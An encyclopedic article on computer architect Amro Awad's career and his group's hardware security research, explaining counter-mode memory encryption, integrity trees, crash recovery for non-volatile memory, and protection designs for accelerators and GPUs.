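# Amro Awad's career, hardware security research and part in AI governance

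## Education, posts and honours

Amro Awad is a computer architect and an Associate Professor in Electrical Engineering at the University of Oxford. Computer architecture is the design of processors, memory systems and the hardware interfaces between them. Awad specialises in security, designing hardware that keeps data secret and unaltered even when an attacker has access to the machine itself.

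An attacker with physical access to a computer can bypass the operating system and the processor's permission checks, which a remote hacker's program would have to get past before it could access another program's data. They can pull out a memory module and read it on another machine, or attach a probe to the wires between processor and memory and read or change the data as it passes. Software can do little to stop these attacks because they don't go through it, so the hardware has to encrypt whatever leaves the processor and check whatever comes back.

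How much the hardware must do depends on the threat model, which defines what an attacker can do and which parts of the system the designer trusts. On his University College, Oxford web page, *Amro Awad*, he names in particular the threats of physical access to computing systems and a compromised semiconductor supply chain. A compromised supply chain is difficult to deal with because a chip or memory module may be tampered with before it reaches the buyer, so the designer cannot simply trust every part of the system.

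Much of his research concerns non-volatile memory (NVM), which keeps its contents when the power is off. Engineers call it persistent memory when programs use it directly to keep data. In 2022, NC State University quoted Awad as saying that NVM is appealing because it combines fast access with data that survive a crash or a power cut. This also makes data easier to steal, because an NVM module keeps its contents after someone unplugs it, whereas an ordinary memory module soon loses them.

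Anyone who rents a server faces a related problem, because someone else controls the machine that handles their data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine that shields the code and data inside it from everything else, including the operating system. Confidential computing uses TEEs to protect data while someone else's machine is processing it. The customer still needs reason to believe that the remote machine is set up as promised. Attestation provides this through signed evidence from the hardware about which code and configuration it is running.

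In *Computer Engineering Researcher Focuses on Designing Secure Architectures*, a University of Central Florida (UCF) profile from his years there, Awad argued for dealing with security early in a chip's design. Most attacks target software, he said, but researchers had begun to find weaknesses in hardware too. His example was Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in virtually all modern microprocessors that let a malicious program steal passwords and other sensitive data. Owners could either install patches that slowed their machines or leave them vulnerable. He wanted architects to be "building in security features at design time" instead. The example fits his own research only loosely, since Meltdown and Spectre need no physical access to the computer, but the point about the drawbacks of late repairs applies to both.

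### Education and first posts

Awad took his bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Jordan University of Science and Technology in 2011, according to his staff profile at North Carolina State University (NC State). Earlier that year, at an undergraduate research conference, he presented a paper with three co-authors on how to unsend an e-mail. He then moved to NC State, in Raleigh, for a master's degree and a doctorate, both in computer engineering.

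He finished the doctorate in autumn 2016. Soon afterwards he gave a talk, listed by UCF as *Towards Efficient Integration of Emerging Non-Volatile Memory Technologies in Future Systems*, which also covered secure processor design for such memories. So the two themes of his later career were present by the time he graduated. A third, which he has since mostly dropped, was workload cloning, which means building an artificial program that uses memory in the same pattern as a real one.

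As a doctoral student, he also spent periods at Los Alamos National Laboratory, HP Labs and AMD Research. *Amro Awad*, a speaker biography from the 2018 supercomputing conference SC18, places all three during his PhD but gives no dates. His papers offer some clues to the timing. Awad wrote a technical report for Los Alamos with Brett Kettering and Yan Solihin in 2014, and the three published a conference paper on fast storage interfaces the following year. *Silent Shredder* (Awad, Manadhata and colleagues, 2015), which came out of HP Labs, describes a more efficient way to clear one program's data from memory before another program gets the space. Three of its five authors worked at HP Labs.

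Solihin, then at NC State, co-wrote every paper from 2014 to 2016 on the publication list that Awad's group keeps, SACA's *Peer-Reviewed Publications and PrePrints*. He probably supervised Awad's doctorate, since doctoral students usually publish with their supervisors. Co-authorship does not prove this, because the two men also wrote together in 2019 and 2022, when Awad had doctoral students of his own.

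After his PhD, Awad joined Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico, a US government laboratory that works mainly on nuclear weapons. As a Senior Member of Technical Staff in the Scalable Computer Architecture group, he modelled and evaluated future supercomputers. By autumn 2017, about a year after finishing the doctorate, he had left for a university post, though he continued to publish with Sandia's researchers for years.

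### Central Florida and NC State

UCF hired Awad as an assistant professor in autumn 2017, and he stayed for three years. His first doctoral students there included Kazi Abu Zubair and Mao Ye, who both worked on recovering protected NVM after a crash. The university's record for Ye's *Enabling Recovery of Secure Non-Volatile Memories* (2020) lists Awad as the advisor. UCF offered three of the group's inventions for licence, all for NVM systems. In 2019 Awad gave the keynote at a workshop on built-in hardware security, speaking about processors for persistent memory.

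In autumn 2020 he returned to NC State as a faculty member and led a group called Secure and Advanced Computer Architecture (SACA). The university still called him an assistant professor in an announcement of June 6, 2023, but Oxford says he was a tenured Associate Professor when he left in the spring of 2024. He therefore seems to have received tenure, which in the United States means a permanent post, in his last year there.

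Oxford's biographies also mention periods at the chip company MediaTek USA and at the US Air Force's research laboratory, without dates. The 2018 conference biography mentions neither, and the NC State profile mentions the Air Force laboratory but not MediaTek. If each biography was complete when he supplied it, the Air Force work came after 2018 and MediaTek later still. This order is a guess, because short biographies often leave things out.

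### Oxford

Awad joined Oxford's Department of Engineering Science in May 2024. The University of Oxford's *New Departmental Lecturers and Associate Professors* (2024), a staff notice dated June 26, lists him as Associate Professor in Electrical Engineering, with a focus on Digital Technologies. Like many Oxford academics, he also holds a college post, as Weir Fellow and Praelector in Engineering at University College. The college uses "praelector" for a fellow in charge of teaching a subject; the department uses the more common term, Tutorial Fellow.

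Awad teaches courses in computer architecture and computer engineering for the department. He also gives tutorials in mathematics, electrical engineering and introductory computer engineering at his college. Tutorials are small-group classes, and Oxford relies on them for much of its undergraduate teaching.

Oxford often calls him "Professor Awad", which can mislead readers from elsewhere. "Professor" is a form of address for his grade, Associate Professor, and does not mean that he holds a full professorship. The same staff notice uses "Professor" for two colleagues who had just received the title of Associate Professor, and "Dr" for the new departmental lecturers. There is no sign of a promotion since. His current staff profile, the University of Oxford's *Amro Awad*, is headed "Professor" but lists his grade as Associate Professor.

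SACA moved to Oxford with him and was renamed OSCAR. By April 2024, just before the move, four doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers had finished working under him. He is also a faculty affiliate of Oxford's AI governance initiative.

### Honours, editorships and patents

Awad's biographies list membership of the HPCA Hall of Fame first among the honours. Computer architects value conferences more than journals, and HPCA, the IEEE International Symposium on High-Performance Computer Architecture, is one of the handful where the field publishes its best work. Georgia Tech's *Krishna Inducted into HPCA Hall of Fame* (2022) explains that membership goes to researchers with eight or more papers at the symposium, so no committee assesses a candidate's career. Ten people qualified in 2022.

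Awad's group lists one of his eight HPCA papers in 2014, two each in 2021 and 2022, and three in 2023, so he cannot have qualified for the honour before 2023. He is first author only of the 2014 paper. On six of the other seven he is listed last, the usual place for the head of a research group, so the honour reflects his group's productivity at least as much as his own. RankDBLP's *Amro Awad*, an automatically generated index, lists two further HPCA papers, from 2024 and 2025. It lists 88 publications in all, though it counts some work twice, as a preprint and as the finished paper.

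Awad received both of his named awards from NC State in 2023. He was one of 25 people in the 2022–23 class of Goodnight Early Career Innovators, a programme that rewards promising junior faculty in STEM or STEM education. He also received the R. Ray Bennett Faculty Fellow Award for the same academic year. Both are awards the university gives its own staff, so they show his employer's opinion of him more than his standing in the field.

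Conference reviewers supply an outside view. Three of his papers have been best-paper candidates, meaning that they made a conference's shortlist:

- ProMT, at the International Conference on Supercomputing in 2021, which makes tamper checks cheaper for the parts of an NVM that programs write to most
- a paper at the IEEE virtual reality conference in 2022, about working out what people type on keyboards that exist only in the air in front of them
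- CryptoMMU, at the MICRO conference in 2023, on controlling which memory an accelerator can reach (an accelerator is a chip specialised for certain computations, such as a GPU used for AI)

Unlike the others, the virtual reality paper describes an attack and has nothing to do with memory. Awad has a sideline in this kind of work, including an earlier paper on spying on what people type in virtual reality headsets.

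He has also helped run conferences and journals. He was general chair of the IEEE International Symposium on Workload Characterization in 2019, responsible for the whole event, and a programme committee chair of the IEEE International Conference on Computer Design in 2022, overseeing the review and selection of papers. He became an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Architecture and Code Optimization* in February 2024 and of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, where his group had published repeatedly, in February 2025. Associate editors find reviewers for submitted papers and recommend which to accept. Journals tend to choose people whose judgement they already know from their papers and reviews.

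Awad held nine US patents as of April 2024, according to his University of Oxford affiliate profile, *Amro Awad*. An older NC State profile lists six granted and several pending. His group's website lists seven early applications. Three of them cover the HP Labs method for clearing memory. Others deal with workload cloning, hiding from an eavesdropper which memory addresses a processor is using, and limiting wear in NVM, whose cells tolerate only so many writes. The seventh, on the processor's records of where data sits in memory, is listed with a note that he "contributed to" it.

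### Funders and collaborators

Five US bodies had funded his group by the time of the NC State profile: DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for long-range research), the National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandia, the Naval Surface Warfare Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The profile does not break down the funding by amount or project. Three of the five belong to the Department of Defense and Sandia is part of the nuclear weapons complex, so only the NSF has a purely civilian purpose. Military interest in his work is unsurprising, because the two threats Awad singles out are ones that militaries have to consider: an enemy could capture equipment and take it apart, or a supplier could tamper with a component.

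Awad's main collaborators come largely from the places where he has worked. Clayton Hughes and Simon Hammond of Sandia began publishing with him in 2017, chiefly on memory for supercomputers, and Hughes was still publishing with him in 2024. At UCF his most regular collaborator was David Mohaisen, a security researcher who co-wrote several of the NVM papers and the one on air-typing. At NC State he worked with Huiyang Zhou on memory protection for GPUs, with James Tuck on persistent memory, and with Aydin Aysu on reconfigurable chips that several customers share. His co-authors at HP Labs were Pratyusa Manadhata, Stuart Haber and William Horne. Abhishek Bhattacharjee of Yale, who worked on CryptoMMU, is one of the few from an institution where Awad never held a post. At Oxford he has published with Noa Zilberman, who is in the same department, according to the University of Oxford's *Two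 more Oxford engineers join Alan Turing Institute Fellows* (2024). Their joint paper appeared in 2025, the year after Awad arrived.

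## Protecting memory that keeps data without power

Because a stolen NVM module keeps its contents, the processor has to encrypt whatever it stores there. Computer architects call a memory secure if the processor also checks for tampering when it reads the data back. They had developed methods for this on ordinary memory before Awad began his doctorate, but those methods have high overhead on NVM.

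Phase-change memory, the type of NVM that most of this research assumes, wears out after about 100 million writes to a cell, according to Awad and colleagues' slides on Silent Shredder. Writes are also slow. In their simulation, a write took 150 nanoseconds and a read took 75. Engineers can reduce wear by rewriting only the bits that have changed, but encryption largely defeats this, because changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the encrypted version. Encryption also needs its own records, called security metadata, and updating them requires more writes. Much of Awad's work on NVM looks for ways to avoid these writes.

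The results in this section all come from simulations published between 2016 and 2021, and none of the teams built a chip. The researchers ran standard test programs on Gem5, a detailed software model of a computer, usually one with 16 GB of phase-change memory.

### Counter-mode encryption

A processor reads and writes memory in lines of 64 bytes. Encrypting each line directly with a cipher such as AES would slow down every read, because decryption could not start until the line had arrived. Identical lines would also look identical once encrypted, which would help an attacker guess their contents.

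Counter-mode encryption avoids both problems by running the cipher on a number that changes at every write. Each line has a counter. To write a line, the memory controller (the part of the processor that handles traffic with the memory) takes three steps:

1. It adds one to the line's counter.
2. It combines the counter with the line's address and encrypts the result with a secret key. The output, called a one-time pad, is a string of random-looking bits as long as the line.
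3. It XORs the data with the pad and sends the result to memory. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

If the data are 1011 and the pad is 0110, XORing them gives the encrypted version, 1101. To read the line, the controller makes the same pad and XORs it with 1101 to get back 1011. It can prepare the pad while it waits for the line to arrive, so decryption adds hardly any delay.

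The counters do not have to be secret, but the controller must never use the same value twice for the same line under the same key, because two pieces of data would then share a pad. Suppose an attacker knows that the first piece was 0000 and sees it pass along the wires encrypted as 0110. XORing zeros with the pad leaves the pad unchanged, so the pad is 0110. When the second piece goes past as 1101, the attacker can XOR it with 0110 to recover the data, 1011, without breaking the cipher or learning the key.

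Large counters take up space, so many designs split them. The 64 lines in a 4 KB page of memory share one 64-bit major counter, and each line has its own seven-bit minor counter. These counters total 512 bits, which is exactly one line. When a minor counter runs out of its 128 values, the controller increments the major counter, resets the minor counters and re-encrypts the whole page.

### Integrity trees

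Encryption hides data but does not prevent tampering. The processor therefore stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each line, a short tag that it computes from the data and the counter. An attacker cannot make a valid tag for altered data, but can copy a line with its counter and tag and put all three back later. In this replay attack, the old tag still matches the old data and counter, so the processor accepts out-of-date data and may then reuse a counter.

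An integrity tree detects the replay. Awad's group most often uses the Bonsai Merkle tree, which starts from the lines that hold the counters. The processor reduces each line to an eight-byte hash, a kind of fingerprint. Eight hashes fill a new line, which the processor hashes in turn, and so on up to a single root that never leaves the chip. Every write changes a counter and therefore every hash above it, including the root. An attacker who restores Monday's counter can also restore the old hashes above it in memory, but they can't change the root, so the restored hashes won't match it.

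Reading takes fairly little work because the processor keeps recently used parts of the tree in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. It has already checked those parts, so it can stop moving up the tree when it reaches one. Writing takes more work because it affects every level of the tree.

### Silent Shredder

Before an operating system gives a page of memory to another program, it normally overwrites the page with zeros, which is known as shredding. On NVM, shredding a page takes 64 slow writes that wear out the cells and store nothing useful. In the graph-analysis programs that Awad and colleagues tested, shredding caused about 42% of memory writes.

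They proposed making the old data unreadable without overwriting it. If the memory already uses counter-mode encryption, the controller only has to change the page's counters, and the old lines will decrypt to nonsense. They considered giving each program its own key, but the controller would then have to know which program made each request, and programs that share data would still need the same key. Raising all 64 minor counters would also work, but they would reach their limit sooner, so they chose to raise the major counter instead.

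Existing software relies on a new page containing zeros rather than nonsense, so Silent Shredder reserves the minor counter value 0 to mean "erased". Suppose a page's major counter is at 7 and its first line's minor counter is at 12. To erase the page, the controller raises the major counter to 8 and sets all 64 minor counters to 0. This change to one line of counters replaces 64 writes. If a program then reads the first line, the controller returns zeros without accessing memory, because the minor counter is 0. When the program writes to the line, the minor counter moves to 1 and encryption continues as usual. A minor counter that runs out restarts at 1, so that 0 still means "erased".

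In the 2016 simulation of an eight-core processor, this cut writes by 48.6% and made reads 3.3 times as fast. The processor completed 6.4% more instructions per cycle, or 19.3% more on the programs that erased the most memory. A program that runs for hours would probably gain less overall, because the simulation covered the phases in which programs start up and build their graphs, when they allocate a lot of new memory.

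A year later, two of the five co-authors, Haber and Manadhata, warned in *Improved Security for Non-Volatile Main Memory* (2017) that using encryption in place of overwriting can be less secure in some circumstances. They proposed updating the major counter with a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to an outsider. Their concern was probably that the old encrypted data stay in the module, and if the controller merely adds one to the counter, an attacker can easily work out its previous value. An attacker who managed to restore that value could make the old data readable again. An integrity tree should detect this, so the proposal probably matters most on a machine without one.

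The other weak point was that Silent Shredder's simulation assumed a battery for the on-chip cache of counters, so that the latest values would survive a power cut. Batteries are expensive and take up room, and Awad's group spent the next few years working on ways to do without them.

### Osiris

The controller updates counters in the cache and copies them to memory later. If the power fails in between, the memory holds new data with an old counter, and the data decrypt to nonsense.

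Losing a counter is dangerous even when nobody needs the data. *Towards Low-Cost Mechanisms to Enable Restoration of Encrypted Non-Volatile Memories* (Ye, Zubair and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could exploit the loss. The attacker runs a program that writes known data, and works out the pad by watching the wires. If the machine then crashes before saving the counter, the controller reads the old value on restart, adds one and protects someone else's data with the pad the attacker already has. An earlier scheme from another group was open to this attack because it saved counters only for data that programs wanted to keep.

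The simple solution is to write every counter change straight to memory, but that doubles the number of writes. In *Osiris* (2018), Ye, Hughes and Awad proposed saving a counter only at every Nth change and working out the missing values after a crash. To recognise the right value, they used error-correcting codes, extra bits that many memories already store with each line to detect and repair faults. Osiris computes these bits from the unencrypted data and then encrypts them with the data. If the controller decrypts the line with the wrong counter, the data and code both come out as nonsense and almost never match.

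Suppose N is 4 and the counter in memory is 20. A program writes to the line three more times, so the counter in the cache is 23 and the data in memory are encrypted with the pad for 23. Then the power fails. On restart, the controller tries 20, 21 and 22, which fail the check, and then 23, which passes. It doesn't need to try higher values, because it would have saved 24 to memory. On a line without faults, the chance that a given wrong counter passes is one in 2<sup>64</sup>. After recovering all the counters, the controller rebuilds the integrity tree and compares its root with the one on the chip, which would expose a replay.

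A variant, Osiris-Plus, lets counters drop out of the cache without saving them and repeats the search each time it needs one again. It uses extra encryption circuits to try the candidates in parallel. Ye and colleagues estimated that four of these circuits would take up about 0.33% of a chip's area. The figures below are their averages for eight programs with N set to 4, compared with a machine with no encryption.

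| How the machine keeps its counters | Extra running time | Extra writes |
|---|---|---|
| Saves every change | 51.5% | 100% |
| Battery-backed cache | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Osiris | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Osiris-Plus | 5.8% | 2.6% |

The 2018 paper's headline comparison, a 5.8% slowdown against 6.6% for the battery-backed design, is therefore for Osiris-Plus. The basic version was a little slower than the battery-backed design, but both versions met the aim of coming close to its speed or beating it without a battery.

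### Anubis and Triad-NVM

Osiris can recover the counters, but slowly. The controller has no record of which ones are out of date, so it has to check every line in memory and then rebuild the whole tree. Ye and colleagues calculated that this would take about 26 seconds for 16 GB. The time grows in proportion to memory size, and NVM was expected to reach terabytes. *Anubis*, a 2019 paper by Zubair and Awad, put the time for 8 TB at 7.8 hours. A service that guarantees 99.999% availability can be down for little more than five minutes a year.

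A crash can only lose metadata that were in the cache, so their solution, Anubis, keeps a small table in the NVM listing the addresses of the counters and tree nodes that the processor has changed in its cache. Maintaining the table takes little work, because the controller adds an address only when it first changes an item and can ignore later changes while the item stays in the cache. After a crash, the controller reads the table, repairs the listed counters by the Osiris method, and then repairs the listed tree nodes from the bottom up. If the resulting root matches the one on the chip, recovery is complete.

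With Anubis, recovery time depends on the size of the cache and hardly at all on the size of the memory. Zubair and Awad give a time of 0.03 seconds, or 0.48 seconds with unusually large 4 MB caches. They describe the improvement as almost ten-million-fold, but 7.8 hours divided by 0.03 seconds is a little under one million. The 7.8 hours is a calculated figure that assumes 100 nanoseconds for each block the controller processes, because simulating so large a memory was impractical. In normal use, Anubis slowed programs by 3.4%, compared with 1.4% for Osiris and 63% for a design that saved every change to the counters and the tree.

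Anubis also handles a kind of tree that Osiris cannot recover. SGX, a TEE technology built into some Intel processors, used a tree of counters in which each node's MAC depends partly on a counter in the node above. This lets the processor update several levels at once, but the tree cannot be rebuilt from the bottom because the lower counters don't determine the upper ones. For these trees, Anubis keeps a protected copy of the cached metadata in NVM. Programs ran 7.9% slower, and every ordinary write required a second write.

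*Triad-NVM* (Awad, Njilla and Ye, 2018) offers another way to recover quickly. At start-up, an operating system already decides which part of an NVM will keep data permanently and which part will serve as ordinary working memory. Triad-NVM gives each part its own key and its own branches of the tree. The key for the working part changes at every restart, so repeating a counter there is harmless because the new key produces a different pad. The system therefore doesn't need to save those counters.

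For the permanent part, the controller saves the counters and the lowest levels of the tree, so after a crash it only has to rebuild the levels above. The owner can choose how many levels to save. Saving one, two or three slowed programs by 4.9%, 10.1% or 15.6%, and the estimated recovery time for 1 TB was about 31, 4 or 0.5 seconds. The advertised recovery time of under four seconds for 8 TB requires saving all three levels, and therefore the 15.6% slowdown. Anubis looks better on both slowdown and recovery time, though the two teams tested different programs. Triad-NVM has a separate advantage when memory is damaged. If the controller saves only the counters, one corrupt counter can make an eighth of the memory or more impossible to verify. Saving the lower levels of the tree as well can narrow the loss to as little as 32 KB.

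Awad and colleagues also estimated that recovery with no saved metadata would take 30 minutes for 1 TB, which implies four hours for 8 TB, about half the time Anubis assumes for Osiris. Either time is far too long for a server, so faster recovery is still needed, but estimates from one research group that differ by a factor of two are clearly rough.

### Rival designs

The obvious weakness of Anubis on SGX-style trees was its extra writes, and Awad's group was among the first to address it. *Phoenix* (Alwadi, Mohaisen and Awad, 2019) found that Anubis added 87% more writes, enough to cut the memory's life almost in half. Most of these writes copy counters from the bottom of the tree, but the controller can recover those counters by trial, as in Osiris. Phoenix stops copying them and so, in simulation, wrote slightly less than an encrypted machine with no recovery.

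A month later Huang and Hua (2019) published a different fix, called STAR, in *A Write-Friendly and Fast-Recovery Scheme for Security Metadata in NVM*. It stores part of each upper counter in unused bits of the MACs below, so the information reaches memory without a separate write. STAR removed up to 87% of the extra writes that Anubis makes. In that configuration, recovery with a 4 MB cache took 0.039 seconds, against 0.020 for Anubis. This looks like a good tradeoff, because hardly anyone would notice the slower recovery after a crash, whereas the extra writes wear out the memory every day.

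Other groups questioned how fast Osiris was. In 2019, *No Compromises*, by Yang, Lu and colleagues, presented cc-NVM, a design that saves changes to the tree in batches and can locate tampered data after a crash. It completed 20.4% more instructions per cycle than Osiris-Plus but made 29.6% more writes. It also ran 18.7% slower than a machine with no crash protection, which implies that Osiris-Plus lost about a third of its speed in the same tests. The original Osiris paper had reported a loss of 5.8%.

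Much of the gap probably comes from how each team handled the integrity tree. Ye and colleagues treated the overhead of checking integrity as negligible and concentrated on the counters. Yang and colleagues made each write wait until the processor had updated the tree up to the root, and every hash added a delay.

Freij, Zhou and Solihin also treated this wait as the main bottleneck in *Bonsai Merkle Forests* (2021). (Zhou and Solihin have written papers with Awad.) An eight-level tree at 40 processor cycles a level takes 320 cycles to update, and writes that must reach memory in order have to queue. Their design splits the tree into many small ones and keeps the roots in a 4 KB on-chip cache that survives a power cut. Frequently used data get the shortest trees. The slowdown fell from 8.5% to 3.5% when only groups of writes had to stay in order, and from 426% to 89% when every write did.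 The abstract gives the improvement as "from 426% to just 3.5%", which mixes the two cases. These figures leave out the stack, which programs use for temporary data. With the stack included, the slowdown in the first case was 19.3%.

It is hard to tell from these comparisons which design is best, because each team simulated its rivals' designs itself, and a single assumption about hashing can change the results by more than the gains the papers report.

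### After Optane

All of this work assumed that large persistent memories would become common. Zubair and Awad expected Intel servers with 6 TB of NVM, and in 2021 Freij and colleagues still cited Intel's Optane as a promising alternative to ordinary memory. In July 2022 Intel announced that it was winding down the Optane business, so the designs lost the hardware most likely to use them.

The recovery schemes lost the most practical value. Ordinary memory loses its contents in a crash, so the processor can choose a new key and restart its counters, with nothing for Osiris or Anubis to recover. They will be useful again only if another persistent memory succeeds. Silent Shredder depends less on NVM because it works on any memory with counter-mode encryption. It would still reduce memory traffic, although the argument about worn-out cells no longer applies. Counter-mode encryption and integrity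 trees were first used with ordinary memory and remain useful there. Awad's group has since worked on protecting GPU memory too.

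## Protecting accelerators and shared hardware

The designs for NVM treat only the processor chip as trusted. This is harder when data move between a processor, a GPU, several memory modules and chips from different makers. A GPU, for example, needs access to the data it works on, so the data can't be confined to the processor. The designer has to decide which parts to trust and work out what an attacker gains if one of them is hostile.

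TEEs only partly solve this problem. Asmussen and Roitzsch (2026) point out that most of them cover only the main processor. Some accelerators have their own TEEs, but a machine with several kinds of TEE is more complicated and has more parts that its user must trust.

Awad's designs differ in which hardware they trust. ObfusMem trusts the memory module, CryptoMMU assumes that an accelerator may be malicious, and Plutus trusts a GPU but not the memory attached to it.

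### ObfusMem

Encrypting data does not hide the memory addresses a program uses, which are normally sent unencrypted, and their order can reveal secrets. Montgomery's ladder, a common method in public-key cryptography, writes to two places in memory in an order that depends on each bit of the secret key, so anyone who can follow the writes can work out the key. *Flat ORAM* describes a 2017 attack of this kind on a 512-bit key.

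Wang (2018) explains in *Towards Efficient Secure Memory Systems with Oblivious RAM* that the processor can't encrypt the addresses, because an ordinary memory module has no computing power to decrypt them. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) instead makes the visible addresses random. The best-known version, Path ORAM, arranges memory as a tree and assigns each block of data to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read one block, the processor fetches every block on its path, assigns the requested block to a new random path, and writes the old path back. If the program reads the same block again, an observer sees a different path.

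ORAM works with ordinary, untrusted memory, but its overhead is very high. In a tree of 20 levels with four blocks per node, each request reads 80 blocks and writes 80 back. The ORAM designs available in 2017 slowed programs roughly tenfold and more than doubled the memory they needed.

That year Awad, Yipeng Wang, Deborah Shands and Yan Solihin proposed ObfusMem, which puts encryption circuits inside the memory module. This was becoming practical because manufacturers had begun to stack memory chips together with layers of logic. The processor authenticates the module, then encrypts each command and address it sends, and the module decrypts them. The encryption has to change with every request, or an observer could still count how often the same address came up. The threat model assumes an attacker who can watch the wires but cannot get inside the processor or the module.

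ObfusMem slowed programs by 10.9% on average. It used no extra memory capacity and added no writes, which is useful for non-volatile memory. Most of its reduction in overhead compared with ORAM comes from assuming that the memory can be trusted. ORAM protects against the memory itself, whereas ObfusMem only protects against someone watching the connection between processor and memory.

A compromised module would therefore see every address. The data could still be safe if the processor encrypted them with its own key and kept an integrity tree. But if the designer had left out the tree because they trusted the module, the attacker could also tamper with the data or replay old versions. Trusting the module is hard to reconcile with Awad's concern about supply chains, because a module altered at the factory might still hold a genuine key and pass authentication.

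Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023) criticise authenticated memory channels on these grounds. They add that such designs need fundamental changes to the memory system and suit only packet-based memory, a small part of the market. Their alternative, SecDDR, works with the directly attached modules that most computers use. It protects against replay attacks, which is a different problem from hiding addresses.

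A University of Oxford profile credits ObfusMem as the first security work to argue for reducing overhead by authenticating memory devices. Aga and Narayanasamy (2017) presented a similar use of "smart memory" in *InvisiMem* at the same conference, so that credit is at least shared. *ShieldCXL*, a later design, continues the idea by replacing ordinary memory with a secure device connected through CXL, a newer interface for attaching memory and accelerators. Other researchers still work on designs that don't trust the memory. Geng and colleagues (2024), in *A New Secure Memory System for Efficient Data Protection and Access Pattern Obfuscation*, report a 20% improvement over Path ORAM combined with Intel's SGX, a modest gain next to ORAM's total overhead.

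### CryptoMMU

An accelerator needs access to memory but should be able to access only the data it is working on. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical addresses using page tables. These tables also record what each program may access, so translating an address also checks permission. Processors keep recent translations in a small cache called a translation lookaside buffer (TLB).

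If a third-party accelerator translated its own addresses, it could make up a physical address and read another program's data. The usual defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates and checks every request from every accelerator. *Border Control*, an earlier proposal for containing untrusted accelerators, describes this arrangement as safe but slow.

Sharing one unit among all the accelerators also scales badly. Each new accelerator adds requests to the unit's queue and displaces translations in its TLB that the others need. Replacing a lost translation takes several reads from memory.

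Alam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *CryptoMMU*, let each accelerator keep its own translations but attach a MAC to each one, so that the accelerator can't alter them:

1. The accelerator asks for a translation. The central unit checks the page tables and returns the physical address with a MAC, which it makes with a key that the accelerator never sees.
2. The accelerator stores both.
3. Whenever it uses the address, it sends the MAC too. The central unit recomputes the MAC and blocks the request if the two don't match.

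The central unit still checks every request, but it no longer has to find the translation each time. If the accelerator changes the address, the MAC won't match, and the accelerator can't make a new one without the key.

The unit chooses the key based on both the device and the program the device is working for, so one accelerator cannot use a MAC issued to another. This detail comes from the patent application, which a US examiner has partly rejected. According to Prosecution Insights, the examiner rejected three claims about the table of keys because the application did not explain well enough how to use the table. The objection is to the patent's drafting and has little bearing on whether the design works.

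Alam and colleagues simulated five designs on Gem5 with varying numbers of accelerators. A rival team has since published its own comparison, *ShareMMU* (2026), which reports slowdowns of 17% for CryptoMMU, 32% for Border Control and 1.66% for ShareMMU, relative to a machine with no protection. Rivals' simulations warrant the same caution here as with NVM, but this one does support CryptoMMU's advantage over Border Control. ShareMMU's main advance is to let accelerators that don't trust one another safely reuse the same translations. CryptoMMU's separate keys prevent this, which probably explains part of the gap between the two.

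### Plutus and Salus

*Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, 2023) protects a GPU's own memory. It assumes that only the GPU chip can be trusted and that an attacker can read, alter or replay anything outside it, including data in memory that another company made and the GPU's manufacturer placed on the same board. Abdullah and colleagues argue that protection on the GPU's side leaves the manufacturer free to buy the cheapest or fastest memory. This approach is the opposite of ObfusMem's. It leaves memory addresses visible, and they suggest adding ORAM if hiding the addresses matters.

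The familiar combination of encryption counters, MACs and an integrity tree works on a GPU but uses up bandwidth, the amount of data that can move to and from memory each second. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once and switches to another group when one has to wait for data, so a short delay does little harm. But together the threads can use nearly all the bandwidth, so every counter or MAC the GPU fetches displaces useful data.

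The GPU that Abdullah and colleagues simulated reads memory in pieces of 32 bytes. If the counter and MAC for a piece are not in the cache, the GPU may have to fetch a 128-byte block of counters and another 32 bytes containing the MAC. That is 160 bytes of metadata for 32 bytes of data, not counting any reads of the tree. For programs that access memory irregularly, metadata can increase memory traffic by more than 200%.

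Yuan, Solihin and Zhou had already cut the average slowdown from 59% to 17% in *PSSM* (2021) by giving each section of a GPU's memory its own metadata. Awad then worked with them on *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* (2022), which avoids fetching counters for data that the GPU only reads. Plutus starts from PSSM and adds three techniques.

The most original one checks data without fetching a MAC. It relies on AES-XTS, a type of encryption that works on 16-byte blocks. Changing any encrypted bit makes the whole block decrypt to random-looking data. In counter mode, by contrast, changing one encrypted bit changes only the same bit of the decrypted data. In the earlier example, 1101 decrypts to 1011 with the pad 0110. If an attacker changes 1101 to 0101, the result is 0011, which differs only in the first bit.

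GPU programs often reuse the same values, so Plutus keeps a list of 256 recent ones. It divides each decrypted block into four 32-bit values and looks for them in the list, ignoring the last four bits of each. If it finds at least three, it accepts the block. Otherwise it fetches the MAC as usual.

Plutus compares 28 bits, so a random value has a 256 in 2<sup>28</sup> chance, or one in 2<sup>20</sup>, of matching something in the list. Plutus accepts a block if three values out of four match, which can happen in four ways, so the chance of accepting a tampered block is about 4 × 2<sup>−60</sup>, or one in 2<sup>58</sup>. The team's target was one in 2<sup>56</sup>, the security of the 56-bit MACs in Intel's SGX. Requiring only two matches would miss that target, because the probability would rise to about six in 2<sup>40</sup>.

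The technique leaks a little information, because an attacker who can tell when the GPU fetches a MAC learns something about how common the data's values are. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge this leak and suggest hiding it with random extra accesses, although these would use some of the bandwidth that the technique saves.

The second technique uses three-bit counters for data that programs rarely write to, and switches to full-size counters when the small ones run out. The third fetches metadata in 32-byte pieces, where PSSM often needs 128 bytes. This makes the integrity tree larger (1.33 MB compared with 145 KB) but avoids reading parts of it that the GPU doesn't need.

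| Technique | Average gain in speed over PSSM |
|---|---|
| Checking data by their values | 4.94% |
| Small counters | 2.07% |
| Smaller pieces of metadata | 10.57% |
| All three | 16.86% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from the simplest change. Together, the three techniques also cut metadata traffic by 48.14% and the extra power that security requires from 36.9% to 17.8%. The paper's conclusion gives lower figures, 11.65% for speed and 42.14% for traffic. These are probably left over from an earlier draft, since the abstract and the results section agree on the higher ones.

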